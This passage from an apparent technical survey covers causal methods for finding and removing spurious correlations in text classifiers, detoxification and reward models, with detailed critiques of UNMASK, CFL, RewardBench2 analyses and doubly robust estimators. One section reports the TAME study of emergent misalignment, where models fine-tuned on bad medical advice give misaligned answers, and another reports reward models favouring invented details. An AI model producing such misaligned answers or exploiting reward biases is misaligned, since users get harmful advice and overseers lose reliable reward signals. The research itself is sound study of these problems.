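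The edits themselves could also cause a shift. A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept their label (45 of 50 on MNLI and 49 of 50 on the toxicity data). The MNLI failures were borderline, such as softening "never" to "rarely", but a good model should still become less confident of a contradiction after such an edit. If this happens in a tenth of the pairs, it could account for part of a seven-point shift. It probably does not explain the three BERT-only results, because RoBERTa's predictions barely changed on the same edits. Edited texts also contain GPT-4o's phrasing, while the originals do not. Rewriting each text twice would reduce this difference.

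### Using the confirmed attributes to correct the classifiers

The same lines of Python can sort the training data into groups with and without each attribute, and Ravuru and Srivastava used these groups to compare several correction methods. On MNLI, the best was a product of experts, which trains a weak model on the suspect attributes alone and combines its predictions with the main model's during training, so that the main model gains less from learning the same attributes. They tested it on HANS, where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but often does not follow from it, and guessing scores 50%. With extra weighting of the groups, the method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points.

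HANS is an imperfect measure of reliance on shared words. Joshi and colleagues found that BERT got only 12.9% of its non-entailment examples right, compared with 82.5% of the non-entailment examples with high word overlap in MNLI itself. HANS also contains grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as certain passive sentences, so an improvement there can reflect more than a weaker overlap shortcut. And much of the gain does not require UNMASK. With an ordinary product of experts, attributes from a simple PMI list brought BERT to 60.5% on HANS, against 63.8% for UNMASK's list. (The PMI figure comes from a single training seed and the other is an average of three.)

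The second test used CivilComments, a dataset of online comments with toxicity labels. It measured worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of 16 combinations of label and mentioned identity. Retraining only BERT's last layer on groups balanced using UNMASK's attributes raised this from 58.97% to 71.84%. The strongest simpler discovery method, a PMI list put through the same statistical filter, reached 68.19% with the same retraining. Earlier work with hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%. The top ten words by PMI were all insults, whereas UNMASK's attributes covered six of the eight labelled identities, missing only "male" and "female", even though nobody had told GPT-4o which identities to look for.

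The causal test contributed little to that result. Using all ten attributes that passed the statistical filter gave 70.67%, and dropping the one that failed a stricter editing test gave 71.84%. Results varied by two to three points between training runs, so this difference could be noise. Most of the improvement over PMI seems to come from GPT-4o's wider range of candidates.

The ranking of the correction methods also reversed between the two tasks. Retraining the last layer worked best on CivilComments, but on MNLI it lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%. The product of experts did best on HANS but reached only 66.0% on CivilComments, compared with 69.3% when it used the plain PMI list. For all eight identities, UNMASK's attributes made this method more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones than the average of the simpler lists, so a moderator using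 it would get fewer false alarms but miss more abuse.

A classifier can rely on an attribute that is not spurious. The largest shift on CivilComments, −66.8 points in BERT, came from removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are often the reason a comment is toxic and so should carry some weight. The shifts for terms about race, religion and sexual orientation ranged from −43 to −52 points, but these are upper bounds. When a comment contained several of the ten attributes, GPT-4o tried to remove them all, so part of the shift for a religious term may come from an insult removed along with it. The stricter test removed one attribute and kept the others, and all of the ten except interjections still passed for BERT.

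### Why no sentiment word was confirmed

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the procedure on two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2. It selected ten attributes in each set, all of them groups of words such as "superb" and "excellent" or "stupid" and "crap". Eight groups in IMDB and five in SST-2 occurred often enough to test, and the edits confirmed none of them. The average shift was −0.67 points in IMDB and −0.26 in SST-2. Ravuru and Srivastava call this the correct outcome because sentiment words express what the task measures and are not shortcuts.

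That explanation does not fit the CivilComments result, in which words that often make a comment toxic produced the largest shift. The restriction on the edits explains the null result better. GPT-4o had to remove "superb" while keeping the review positive, and IMDB reviews average 231 words and most likely include other praise. An unchanged prediction shows only that the prediction does not depend on that one word.

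Measuring changes in probability can also hide a model's reliance on a word. Suppose a model adds up evidence on the log-odds scale and "superb" contributes 1.5. In a review with total log-odds of 5, removing the word lowers the probability of "positive" from 99.3% to 97.1%, too small a change for UNMASK to count. In a review with log-odds of 1, removing it lowers the probability from 73% to 38%. The model relies on the word equally in both reviews. Measuring the change in log-odds, as Matton and colleagues did for gender in biographies, avoids this problem.

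Another of Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments suggests that the model does use what these words convey. They erased the directions associated with the eight IMDB attributes from BERT's internal representation, and accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. Erasure removes much more than deleting a word does, since related words share the same directions, but a model that did not use the information would not have lost about 20 points. All the sentiment results come from a single training run of one model.

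The null result could therefore mean either that the attribute is genuine or that the model doesn't use it. Wang, Yang and colleagues treated a stable prediction as a sign that a word is genuine, because replacing it with a synonym preserves its meaning. Judging whether the model gives "superb" the right weight would also require knowing how the word affects the label, but these edits hold the label fixed.

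### Attributes that code cannot express

Because UNMASK uses a line of Python to detect each attribute, it can count bullet points but misses attributes that depend on meaning, such as flattery, topic, tone or style. Its causal results come only from BERT and RoBERTa, small classifiers from 2018 and 2019. Ravuru and Srivastava chose these models because earlier researchers had already established which shortcuts they use. This makes them a good check on the method, but they are a poor guide to current models.

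They also applied the first three steps to RewardBench2, a set of prompts with chosen and rejected answers for evaluating reward models. Different subsets gave very different lists:

- In the safety subset, a refusal in response to a prompt about personal information predicted the chosen answer with an odds ratio of 161.
- In the maths subset, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" did so with an odds ratio of 22.7.
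- In the subset on staying focused, answers of more than 300 words tended to be the rejected ones, with an odds ratio of 6.4.
- In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidates passed.

Ravuru and Srivastava call the findings known reward-model biases, but they did not test a reward model, so the lists describe only the benchmark. Some of the correlations may be appropriate, since refusing to disclose personal information is often the right answer. The preference for shorter answers in the focus subset would even penalise a reward model that favoured longer ones.

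Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched preference data for candidate attributes without requiring that each be written as code. They represented each pair of answers by the difference between their embeddings (numerical summaries of the texts) and trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses each difference using a few active features. A language model then described each feature in words, based on five example pairs. One feature was "frames things optimistically, omitting critique", which would be hard to write as a Python test. In votes from the website LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points after adjustment for length, the only adjustment they made. They note that the features may not have caused the annotators' choices, and that a model can learn a feature whether or not it is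 causal.

Reward models can be tested much as classifiers are, by editing the answers they score. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose attributes that seemed more common in high-scoring answers, then refine the most promising over several rounds. For each attribute, other models rewrote answers to produce versions with and without it. An attribute counted as a bias if the reward model Skywork-V2-8B scored the version with it higher but Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, preferred the version without it. Ten of the 17 final candidates passed this test on unseen prompts, including putting three spaces between words in answers about political opinions. In a follow-up test, adding invented details about events that never happened raised the average reward by 2.5 points, although the judge preferred those answers only 16%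 of the time. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used the same general approach to find six candidate biases in 50 pairs of answers scored by another reward model, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

The judge's standards determine what counts as a bias here. One of the ten was suggesting a mental health professional to conspiracy believers if the topic was distressing them, which many people would consider good advice. When Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy planted known biases in a reward model, the language model often missed attributes that were very rare or nearly universal in the sampled answers, because there was then little to compare. It was most likely to propose the right attribute when a fair share of the answers had it and a fair share did not. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues avoid having to name an attribute by inferring a hidden factor from the weight updates during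 fine-tuning.

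## Measuring a word's effect by replacing it, and fine-tuning on the scores

When the candidate attribute is a single word, the simplest intervention is to replace only that word. *CFL* (Madhavan, Garg and colleagues, 2023) uses this to make text generators less toxic. Earlier detoxification methods made models worse at handling text about marginalised groups, because words such as "Muslim" and "female" often occur in toxic sentences. *CFL* aims to penalise abusive words but not the words that merely appear beside them.

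### Mask, replace, rescore, average

Their method gives each word a score in four steps:

1. Take a sentence that contains the word, and mask the word.
2. Fill the gap with likely alternatives from a masked language model, such as BERT, which guesses missing words from the words around them.
3. Run a toxicity classifier on the original sentence and on each altered one, and subtract the average altered score from the original score.
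4. Average this difference over all the sentences in the dataset that contain the word.

As a formula,

$$\text{ATE}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{s \in D,\, w \in s}\Big[f(s) - \mathbb{E}_{w'}\big[f(s')\big]\Big],$$

where $f$ is the classifier's estimated probability of toxicity, $D$ is the dataset, and $s'$ is the sentence $s$ with $w'$ in place of $w$.

Madhavan and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Gender1 people are stupid", where "Gender1" stands for a real group word. The classifier gives it a toxicity score of 0.92. Replacing the group word produces "Gender2 people are stupid" (0.90) and "Many people are stupid" (0.86), which average 0.88, so the group word's effect in this sentence is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04. Replacing "stupid" with "smart" (0.04) or "beautiful" (0.06) gives an average of 0.05, so the effect of "stupid" is 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87. Counting how often each word occurs in toxic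 sentences could have given the group word and "stupid" similar scores.

This estimate averages only over sentences that already contain the word, so it is strictly what statisticians call the effect on the treated rather than the ATE defined earlier. It also measures the word's effect on a model, because the classifier's score stands in for the correct label.

For the real scores, Madhavan and colleagues used three classifiers that detect offence, abuse and hate. All three are based on HateBERT, a version of BERT retrained for abusive language. Scoring every word in two datasets of labelled comments took 45 minutes on one graphics processor. "Muslim" scored between 0.04 and 0.07 on the three classifiers, and "Hispanic" scored between −0.08 and −0.06. "Women" scored 0.01 for abuse and offence but 0.11 for hate.

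### From word scores to a training loss

CFL stores the scores in lookup tables, one for each classifier. It then scores a whole sentence by taking either the highest word score or the sum:

$$A_{\max}(s) = \max_i \text{ATE}(w_i), \qquad A_{\text{sum}}(s) = \sum_i \text{ATE}(w_i).$$

If the table held the effects from the example, and "people" and "are" scored zero, the sentence would score 0.87 by the maximum and 0.91 by the sum. The maximum depends only on the worst word, so a sentence with five insults scores no higher than one with only the worst of them. The sum includes every insult, but a model can then lower its loss by adding words with negative scores, such as "Hispanic". With either method, looking up words is much faster than running a neural classifier on every sentence during training.

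Fine-tuning uses about 20,000 toxic comments as prompts, because the model learns little from the scores unless it generates toxic text. The model generates about 25 completions for each prompt and is trained to lower their scores. Training only on the scores could make the model less fluent, and training it to predict the next word in the toxic comments would teach it to imitate them. Madhavan and colleagues therefore alternate small batches of the score-based training with ordinary language modelling on non-toxic text.

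They do not explain, in the main text or the appendices, how the lookup produces a gradient. Gradient descent requires a loss that changes smoothly with the model's weights. Here the loss depends on words that the model has already chosen, and a tiny change in the weights usually leaves those words as they are. One standard solution is reinforcement learning, which uses the identity

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[A(s)] = \mathbb{E}\big[A(s)\, \nabla \log P(s)\big]$$

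to make high-scoring completions less likely as a whole. Another is to use the model's probability for every possible next word instead of the word it chose. With the sum, the loss would then be

$$\sum_i \sum_w P(w \mid s_{<i})\, \text{ATE}(w),$$

where $s_{<i}$ is the text before position $i$.

This choice matters for the group words that CFL is meant to protect. Suppose a model often continues "Gender1 people are" with an insult. Reinforcement learning would make the insult less likely, but it would also make the model less likely to write "Gender1", since sentences that begin that way score badly on average. Training on the next-word probabilities, with the preceding text held fixed, would penalize only the insult. A low score in the table therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will keep using the group word.

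### Why a spurious word scores at most 0.25

Madhavan and Wadhawan (2023), in *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, set out to prove that replacement protects words that are only correlated with toxicity. Their proof uses a simple word-counting model instead of HateBERT. Each word's rate is the share of sentences containing it that are toxic, and a sentence's score is the highest rate among its words. They make two assumptions:

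- The replacement word has a lower rate than the highest-rated word in the rest of the sentence.
- When a sentence containing the spurious word is toxic, some other word in it has a higher rate.

Let $p$ be the spurious word's own rate. The argument, which they give in full in an appendix, then goes as follows:

1. In a toxic sentence, another word sets the score. It still sets the score after the replacement, so the effect is zero.
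2. In a non-toxic sentence, the spurious word may have the highest rate. Replacing it then lowers the score from $p$ to some smaller number, a drop of at most $p$.
3. By the definition of $p$, non-toxic sentences make up $1-p$ of those that contain the word. The average effect is therefore at most $p(1-p)$.
4. This product is largest when $p$ is one half, where it equals 0.25.

On the invented forum, the identity word has a rate of 0.39, so the limit is 0.39 × 0.61 = 0.24. We treat the insult as a single word with a rate of 0.90 and assume that all other words, including the replacements, have the forum's average rate of 0.22. Replacing the identity word then changes nothing in the 160 insulting comments and lowers the score by 0.17 in the other 240. The average drop is 0.10, or 10 points. This is well below the raw gap of 28.3 points but still too high, because the word's true effect on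 toxicity is zero. The error comes from the word-counting model, in which the identity word itself counts as a sign of toxicity.

The bound can't be used to tell spurious words from harmful ones, because harmful words can also score under 0.25. In the word-counting model no word can score above its own rate, so a mildly rude word that is toxic in a fifth of its uses scores at most 0.20. Madhavan and Wadhawan's second assumption is also about which words occur together, not what a word does. A mild insult that always accompanies a stronger one in toxic comments satisfies it and would count as spurious. An identity word can violate it when a toxic comment contains no abusive word, because the identity word may then have the highest rate in the sentence. An example is "they should all go back where they came from" with the group's name in place of "they".

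The proof also doesn't cover HateBERT or any other classifier that weighs words differently. A classifier that gave 0.9 to every comment containing the word and 0.1 to all others would produce a score of 0.8 for that word. If CFL adds word scores instead of taking the maximum, three spurious words at 0.20 each give a harmless sentence a score of 0.60.

Madhavan and Wadhawan also computed scores for "African", "Black", "female", "gay" and "Hispanic", using seven kinds of classifier on each of two datasets. All 70 scores were between 0 and 0.22. Some were much lower than the classifier's prediction for the word. With gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, "gay" went from 0.653 to 0.204 on one dataset. But the tables contain no insults for comparison, so they can't show that the method separates insults from words like these. Part of the reduction probably comes from the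 subtraction itself. On the other dataset, gradient boosting predicted exactly 0.269 for all five words, which looks like its default output for any text without a word it classifies as toxic. Subtracting the score of a similar sentence removes that default for any word. Where a neural network had predicted 0 for "African", the replacement score was sometimes higher, reaching 0.20.

### Results on GPT-2 and OPT

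Madhavan and colleagues fine-tuned two models that were small even in 2023, the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 and a 350-million-parameter version of OPT. They tested both on 100,000 sentence openings from *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). Each model generated 25 completions per opening, which were scored by Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. The table gives the chance that at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5, before and after fine-tuning.

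| | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, prompt and continuation scored together | 0.237 → 0.120 | 0.966 → 0.966 |
| OPT, continuation only | 0.327 → 0.199 | 0.770 → 0.717 |
| GPT-2, prompt and continuation scored together | 0.179 → 0.108 | 0.978 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2, continuation only | 0.269 → 0.191 | 0.749 → 0.757 |

On non-toxic prompts the improvement is clear. The unchanged 0.966 on toxic prompts is less informative than it looks, because a toxic prompt can push the combined text over the threshold whatever the model adds. The continuations alone show a modest improvement for OPT and none for GPT-2. (The figures for OPT come from the version trained on the maximum, and those for GPT-2 from the version trained on the sum. The two versions gave similar results on both models.)

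Madhavan and colleagues also reported that CFL did better than other detoxification methods on non-toxic prompts, but that comparison is not sound because, as they note, the other methods' figures come from different subsets of the prompts. Those figures match the ones in Gehman and colleagues' 2020 article to within 0.01, and in that article GPT-2 had a 0.47 chance of at least one toxic continuation before any treatment. In Madhavan and colleagues' own measurements, untreated GPT-2 scored 0.179, which is better than every other method in their table except one. Relative reductions are a fairer but still rough guide. Further training on non-toxic text cut the chance from 0.47 to 0.22 in Gehman and colleagues' experiment, a reduction of 53%. CFL's reduction for GPT-2 was 29% when, as in that experiment, only the continuations were scored.

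Changes to Perspective API probably explain part of the difference between the two baselines. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored the same prompts in February 2023 and found that the number the API rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper recommends rescoring all available texts at the same time before comparing methods.

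To test for bias, Madhavan and colleagues used BOLD, a dataset of prompts about gender, race, religion and similar topics. They measured how much fine-tuning increased the language-modelling loss on sentences that mention particular groups, which shows how much worse the model became at predicting text about those groups. The increase was smaller for CFL than for the detoxified models in an earlier study by Welbl and colleagues. This is encouraging, but a method that changes the model less also tends to do less damage, so a fair comparison would need models with equal reductions in toxicity. Madhavan and colleagues ran no human evaluation, and they acknowledge that methods tuned to automatic toxicity scores may do less well with human raters.

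### Prejudiced classifiers and missing context

Replacing a word measures its effect on the classifier's score, and the classifier may be biased. Gehman and colleagues note that toxicity detectors tend to overestimate the toxicity of sentences like "I'm a gay man". If a classifier adds 0.3 whenever a sentence contains "gay", the word will get a score of about 0.3, and CFL will train the generator to avoid it. Replacement removes the confounding in the comments used to compute the scores, but not the confounding the classifier learned from its own training data. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that this problem remains. Having people label a sample of the altered sentences would show how much a word's effect on the classifier's score differs from its effect on the label.

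A single score per word also doesn't account for context. "You are not stupid" gets the full penalty for "stupid", as does a sentence that quotes the insult to object to it. The comment about people going back where they came from gets almost no penalty, because each of its words is harmless in most sentences.

The replacements can also distort the scores. Masked language models choose words that fit the context, so the most likely substitute for an insult in an abusive sentence may be another insult. If half of the replacements for "stupid" in the example had been "dumb", with a toxicity score of 0.90, and the other half had averaged 0.05, the average altered score would have been 0.475, and the effect of "stupid" would have fallen from 0.87 to 0.445. When Madhavan and colleagues switched from one masked language model to another, the scores of only 2% of words changed by more than 0.2.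 That is reassuring for most words, but 0.2 is large compared with the scores of the group words they list, which are 0.11 or less. The two models could also produce similar scores because both replace insults with other insults.

### When two harmful words occur together

The method also underestimates a word's effect when other words in the sentence could produce the label by themselves. For example, removing one of two insults may barely lower the toxicity score. An insult that usually appears with others will therefore get a low score, even though it can make a sentence toxic by itself.

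The same mechanism keeps the scores of group words low. In Madhavan and Wadhawan's proof, a spurious word has no effect in toxic sentences because a worse word is present. The second of two insults would have no effect for the same reason. So a low score for "Muslim" in a dataset of abusive comments may mean that the classifier doesn't rely on the word, or that the surrounding abuse left little room for the score to change. Testing the word in harmless sentences would help distinguish these explanations.

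Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, measured the problem in Kindle book reviews. They estimated how sentiment words affect a review's label by adjusting for the rest of the text (covered in the next section). They grouped the results by the balance of the other sentiment words in the sentence.

| Surplus of other words with the same sentiment | Average effect of a positive word | Average effect of a negative word |
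|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.547 | −0.493 |
| 1 | 0.459 | −0.498 |
| 2 | 0.289 | −0.325 |
| 3 | 0.239 | −0.207 |

Any fixed threshold for calling a word causal would miss some causal words in crowded sentences. The same pattern appears when a word's effect is measured by adjustment instead of replacement, so a better masked language model wouldn't solve the problem.

Cheng and colleagues' solution is to rank words by the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, which Joshi and colleagues had used to describe words like "not". Let $p_1$ be the probability that a sentence is positive with the word, and $p_0$ the probability without it, given the rest of the sentence. If the word never makes a sentence less positive, the two probabilities have simple formulas:

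$$\text{PN} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}, \qquad \text{PS} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}.$$

Necessity (PN) divides the word's effect by the probability that the sentence is positive with the word, and sufficiency (PS) divides it by the probability that the sentence is not positive without the word. If a word multiplies the odds of a positive label by nine, it raises the probability from 50% to 90% in a neutral sentence and from 90% to 98.8% in a sentence with other praise.

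| | Neutral sentence | Sentence with other praise |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Necessity | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Sufficiency | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Necessity falls along with the effect, because a review that already contains "marvelous" would still be positive without "excellent". Only sufficiency stays high. Cheng and colleagues also average a positive word's sufficiency over negative sentences, where other praise is presumably rarer. They still got the best accuracy by weighting necessity and sufficiency equally, so necessity seems to help for other reasons.

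They then fine-tune a classifier in three steps:

1. An initial classifier picks out the words most strongly associated with each label.
2. The method ranks these words by a weighted sum of their necessity and sufficiency. It treats the top share as causal and the rest as spurious. A top share of 20% worked best.
3. A contrastive loss, added to the usual cross-entropy, compares the model's internal representation of each sentence with its representations of two shortened versions. Deleting the spurious words should leave the representation nearly unchanged, and deleting the causal words should change it a lot.

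With $g(s)$ for the representation and "sim" for the cosine similarity between two representations, the loss that matches this description is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\big[\text{sim}(g(s), g(s \setminus W_{\text{causal}})) - \text{sim}(g(s), g(s \setminus W_{\text{spurious}}))\big].$$

(The published formula has the two similarity terms the other way round, which would train the model to do the opposite. This is probably a misprint.)

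Cheng and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on one of three review datasets and tested them on another. Their method beat ordinary fine-tuning in all 18 combinations, by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The more relevant comparison is with four methods that rank words by estimated causal effects. Their method beat the best of these in 14 combinations, usually by less than a point. The largest gain, 3.6 points, came from training RoBERTa on film reviews and testing it on food reviews. In a separate test, their method was better than the other four at picking out words that OpenAI's o1 model and human checkers had marked as causal.

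The formulas fail when a word can change the label in either direction, as "excellent" does after "not". Cheng and colleagues note that the data then give only a range for each probability. They tested only sentiment classification, so it is unclear whether sufficiency would keep insults from being treated as spurious in a toxicity dataset, or improve the training of a text generator.

### Token-level effects in larger models

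Later methods for larger models measure the effects of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes, in context instead of storing one score per word. *Learning to Focus* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. It looked for distracting tokens in maths and coding problems that the teacher solved but the student did not. The candidates were tokens to which the student's loss was sensitive and the teacher's was not. A candidate counted as distracting only if both models answered correctly when it was removed. The student then learned to match the teacher's output on the original problem and on versions with one distracting span removed.

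The teacher models had 70 or 72 billion parameters and the students had 1 to 3 billion. For the largest student, average accuracy on three maths benchmarks was 50.3% with ordinary distillation and 51.9% when Guo and colleagues removed distracting spans from the problems. Also removing them from earlier parts of the answers raised it to 53.2%. Removing the same number of random tokens lowered accuracy on two of the three benchmarks, so the choice of tokens matters. But the method selects deletions that correct wrong answers, and some deletions will do that by luck.

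*MCD* and *When Teachers Mislead* also apply interventions to distillation. *MCD* (2026), which deals with models that process both images and text, scores candidate tokens by partly replacing all of them at once, then checks the highest-scoring set by replacing those tokens completely. Partly replacing the other tokens while scoring each one should reduce the crowding problem, because a second strong token can no longer fully preserve the prediction. *When Teachers Mislead* (2026) removes the whole prompt and compares the teacher's feedback on each token with and without it. If the feedback is strong but hardly depends on the prompt, the method drops that token from the loss, on the grounds that the teacher is probably responding to generic habits of language or format.

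The same kind of measurement can strengthen a dependence instead of removing one. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level*, wanted models to make more use of information about the user. For each token $y_i$ of a reference answer to a query $x$, they computed

$$\log P(y_i \mid \text{user information}, x, y_{<i}) - \log P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

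and used the result, within fixed limits, as that token's weight in the loss. This is an effect on the model itself, so no outside classifier is involved, and the model recomputes the weights as it learns. On models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the weighting improved standard measures of overlap with the user's real text by more than 10% on average. It would give just as much weight to a spurious link between a user's profile and an answer, since the formula measures only whether the model uses the information.

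In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) applied token scores to emergent misalignment. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They scored each token in the training answers by how much this fine-tuning had raised its log-probability. They then fine-tuned new, smaller models on the same answers but left the highest-scoring 40% of tokens out of the loss. These tokens remained in the models' input as context, but the models were not trained to produce them.

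Ordinary fine-tuning made the small Llama model give misaligned answers to 8.6% of unrelated questions. Leaving out the top-scoring tokens reduced this to 0.4%, while leaving out the same number of random tokens gave 8.0%. The corresponding rates for Qwen were 4.5%, 0.1% and 6.4%. In Llama, the top-scoring tokens included few medical terms and many words that expressed unwarranted certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe". In Qwen, such words scored high largely because they were rare.

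Masud and Parvez make clear that their scores are not causal effects. A token whose probability rises a lot during fine-tuning may not cause the misalignment, so the causal evidence comes from the comparison with random masking. That comparison is not entirely fair, because the top-scoring tokens tend to be surprising and contribute more to the loss, so masking them removes more of the training signal. The masked Llama model was also much worse at predicting held-out bad advice, with a perplexity (a measure of how surprising the text is to the model) of 12.5 instead of 6.3. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning less overall. A random mask that removed the same amount of loss would test this. Repeated runs would also help, since each result comes from a single training run.

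## Estimating effects on the label from existing data, and training to match them

Replacing a word measures its effect on a classifier's score. Several estimators instead estimate an attribute's effect on the label, without new human labels, by comparing similar texts with and without the attribute in a large labelled dataset. They divide each text $Z$ into the attribute $T$, which is 1 or 0, and the rest of the text, $X$. They assume that annotators judged only the finished text, so $X$ contains all the confounding.

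### The direct estimate

The simplest approach is to train a classifier $g$ on the labels, run it on every text with and without the attribute, and average the difference:

$$\widehat{\text{ATE}}_{\text{direct}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[g(X_i, 1) - g(X_i, 0)\big].$$

This estimate measures the effect on the output of the model $g$, which stands in for the effect on the label. If $g$ has learned a shortcut, the estimate includes the shortcut's effect. On the invented forum, a classifier whose only input is the identity word gives an estimate of 28.3 points instead of zero, and more comments of the same kind would not change that.

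### Weighting by propensity

A second approach needs no model of the label. It uses the propensity $e(x) = P(T = 1 \mid X = x)$, the probability that a text like $x$ has the attribute, and gives each label a weight:

$$\widehat{\text{ATE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \alpha(Z_i)\,Y_i, \qquad \alpha(Z) = \frac{T}{e(X)} - \frac{1-T}{1-e(X)}.$$

On the forum, 80% of insulting comments contain the word. An insulting comment with the word therefore gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and one without it gets −1/0.2 = −5. The rarer combination's weight is larger in size to make up for its scarcity. The weighted number of toxic comments with the word is 144 × 1.25 + 12 × 3.33 = 220. Without the word it is 36 × 5 + 28 × 1.43 = 220, so the estimated effect is zero.

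The estimate becomes unstable when a propensity is close to 0 or 1. If a text had only a 1% chance of containing the attribute and contains it anyway, its weight is 100. In a dataset of 1,000 comments, changing the label of that one comment would move the estimate by 10 percentage points. Small errors in the propensity can also change the weights a lot. Estimating the chance at 2% instead of 1%, for example, would halve the weight.

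### The doubly robust correction

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct estimate and uses the weights to correct it:

$$\widehat{\text{ATE}}_{\text{DR}} = \widehat{\text{ATE}}_{\text{direct}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \alpha(Z_i)\big(Y_i - g(Z_i)\big).$$

For example, among comments with the word, the forum classifier that sees only the word predicts a toxicity rate 51 points too low for the insulting ones and 34 points too high for the others. Weighted and combined with its errors on comments without the word, these errors give a correction of −28.3 points, which exactly cancels the direct estimate. If instead $g$ were right and the weights wrong, the errors would average zero for every kind of comment, so the correction would be zero.

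Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues (2021), in *RieszNet and ForestRiesz*, give the general rule. With $\alpha_0$ and $g_0$ for the correct weights and the correct label model, the bias is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha(Z) - \alpha_0(Z))(g(Z) - g_0(Z))\big].$$

This is zero if either part is correct. But when both are wrong, a very large error in the weights can make the corrected estimate worse than the uncorrected one.

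### Learning the weights directly

Chernozhukov and colleagues avoid dividing by an estimated probability. Their method relies on the Riesz representation theorem, which guarantees under mild conditions that a single weighting function $\alpha_0$, the Riesz representer, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X,1) - f(X,0)] = \mathbb{E}[\alpha_0(Z)f(Z)]$$

for every reasonably well-behaved function $f$. A network can learn this function as follows:

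1. The aim is to make the network's output $\alpha$ close to $\alpha_0$, so the natural loss is $\mathbb{E}[(\alpha(Z) - \alpha_0(Z))^2]$.
2. Multiplying out gives $\mathbb{E}[\alpha(Z)^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha_0(Z)\alpha(Z)]$ plus a constant. The middle term contains the unknown $\alpha_0$.
3. Since the theorem holds for every $f$, it holds for $\alpha$ itself, so the unknown term equals $\mathbb{E}[\alpha(X,1) - \alpha(X,0)]$.
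4. The loss becomes $\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(Z)^2 - 2(\alpha(X,1) - \alpha(X,0))\big]$, which needs only the texts and their versions with the attribute switched.

For texts with propensity $e$, this loss is smallest when the weights are $1/e$ and $-1/(1-e)$, which are the same as the propensity weights. Propensity training barely penalises predicting 2% instead of 1%, although doing so halves the weight, whereas the Riesz loss penalises errors in the weights directly. The Riesz loss still doesn't solve a lack of overlap. If a kind of text never has the attribute, the loss keeps falling as the weight for that text with the attribute grows, and only limits on the network or its training stop the growth.

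Bansal and Sharma adapted this to text by putting two output layers on one BERT model, one for the label and one for the weights, and combining their outputs in the doubly robust formula. When they tested the word "kill" in online comments, two comments where the word seemed expected got weights of about 1.7 to 1.9, and two where it seemed unusual got about 6.1. They interpreted this as a contrast between violent and non-violent contexts, but one of the "unusual" comments is about killing people in the name of Islamic State.

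### When the text gives the attribute away

For an attribute such as politeness, the propensity given the whole text is always 0 or 1, because anyone who reads the text knows whether it is polite. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) therefore adjusts for much less than the whole text. It fine-tunes DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to predict the outcome twice for each text, once as if it had the attribute and once as if it did not. It then estimates the propensity from those two predictions alone and applies a doubly robust formula. The predictions should exclude the polite phrases themselves but still reflect anything else in the text that affects the outcome.

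They tested this on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes. With strong confounding, little noise and a true effect of 1, the new method's average bias was 0.059, compared with 0.376 for the direct estimate. With weak confounding and no true effect, the direct estimate was less biased, at 0.076 against 0.114. The direct method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect at most 2% of the time, compared with 57% to 87% for the new method. On real complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to get a reply within 15 days, but the adjusted effect of politeness was +20 points, though the true effect is unknown.

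*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) found that the two numbers can still reveal the attribute. In its simulations on Amazon reviews, the attribute was either positive or negative sentiment words, and the median share of reviews to which Gui and Veitch's method gave a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9 was only 2% to 6%. The paper also proves a limit that partly explains this result. If a classifier can recover the attribute from a representation with an error rate of $R$, at most $R/0.1$ of the texts can have propensities in that range, so an error rate of 1% leaves at most a tenth of the texts usable.

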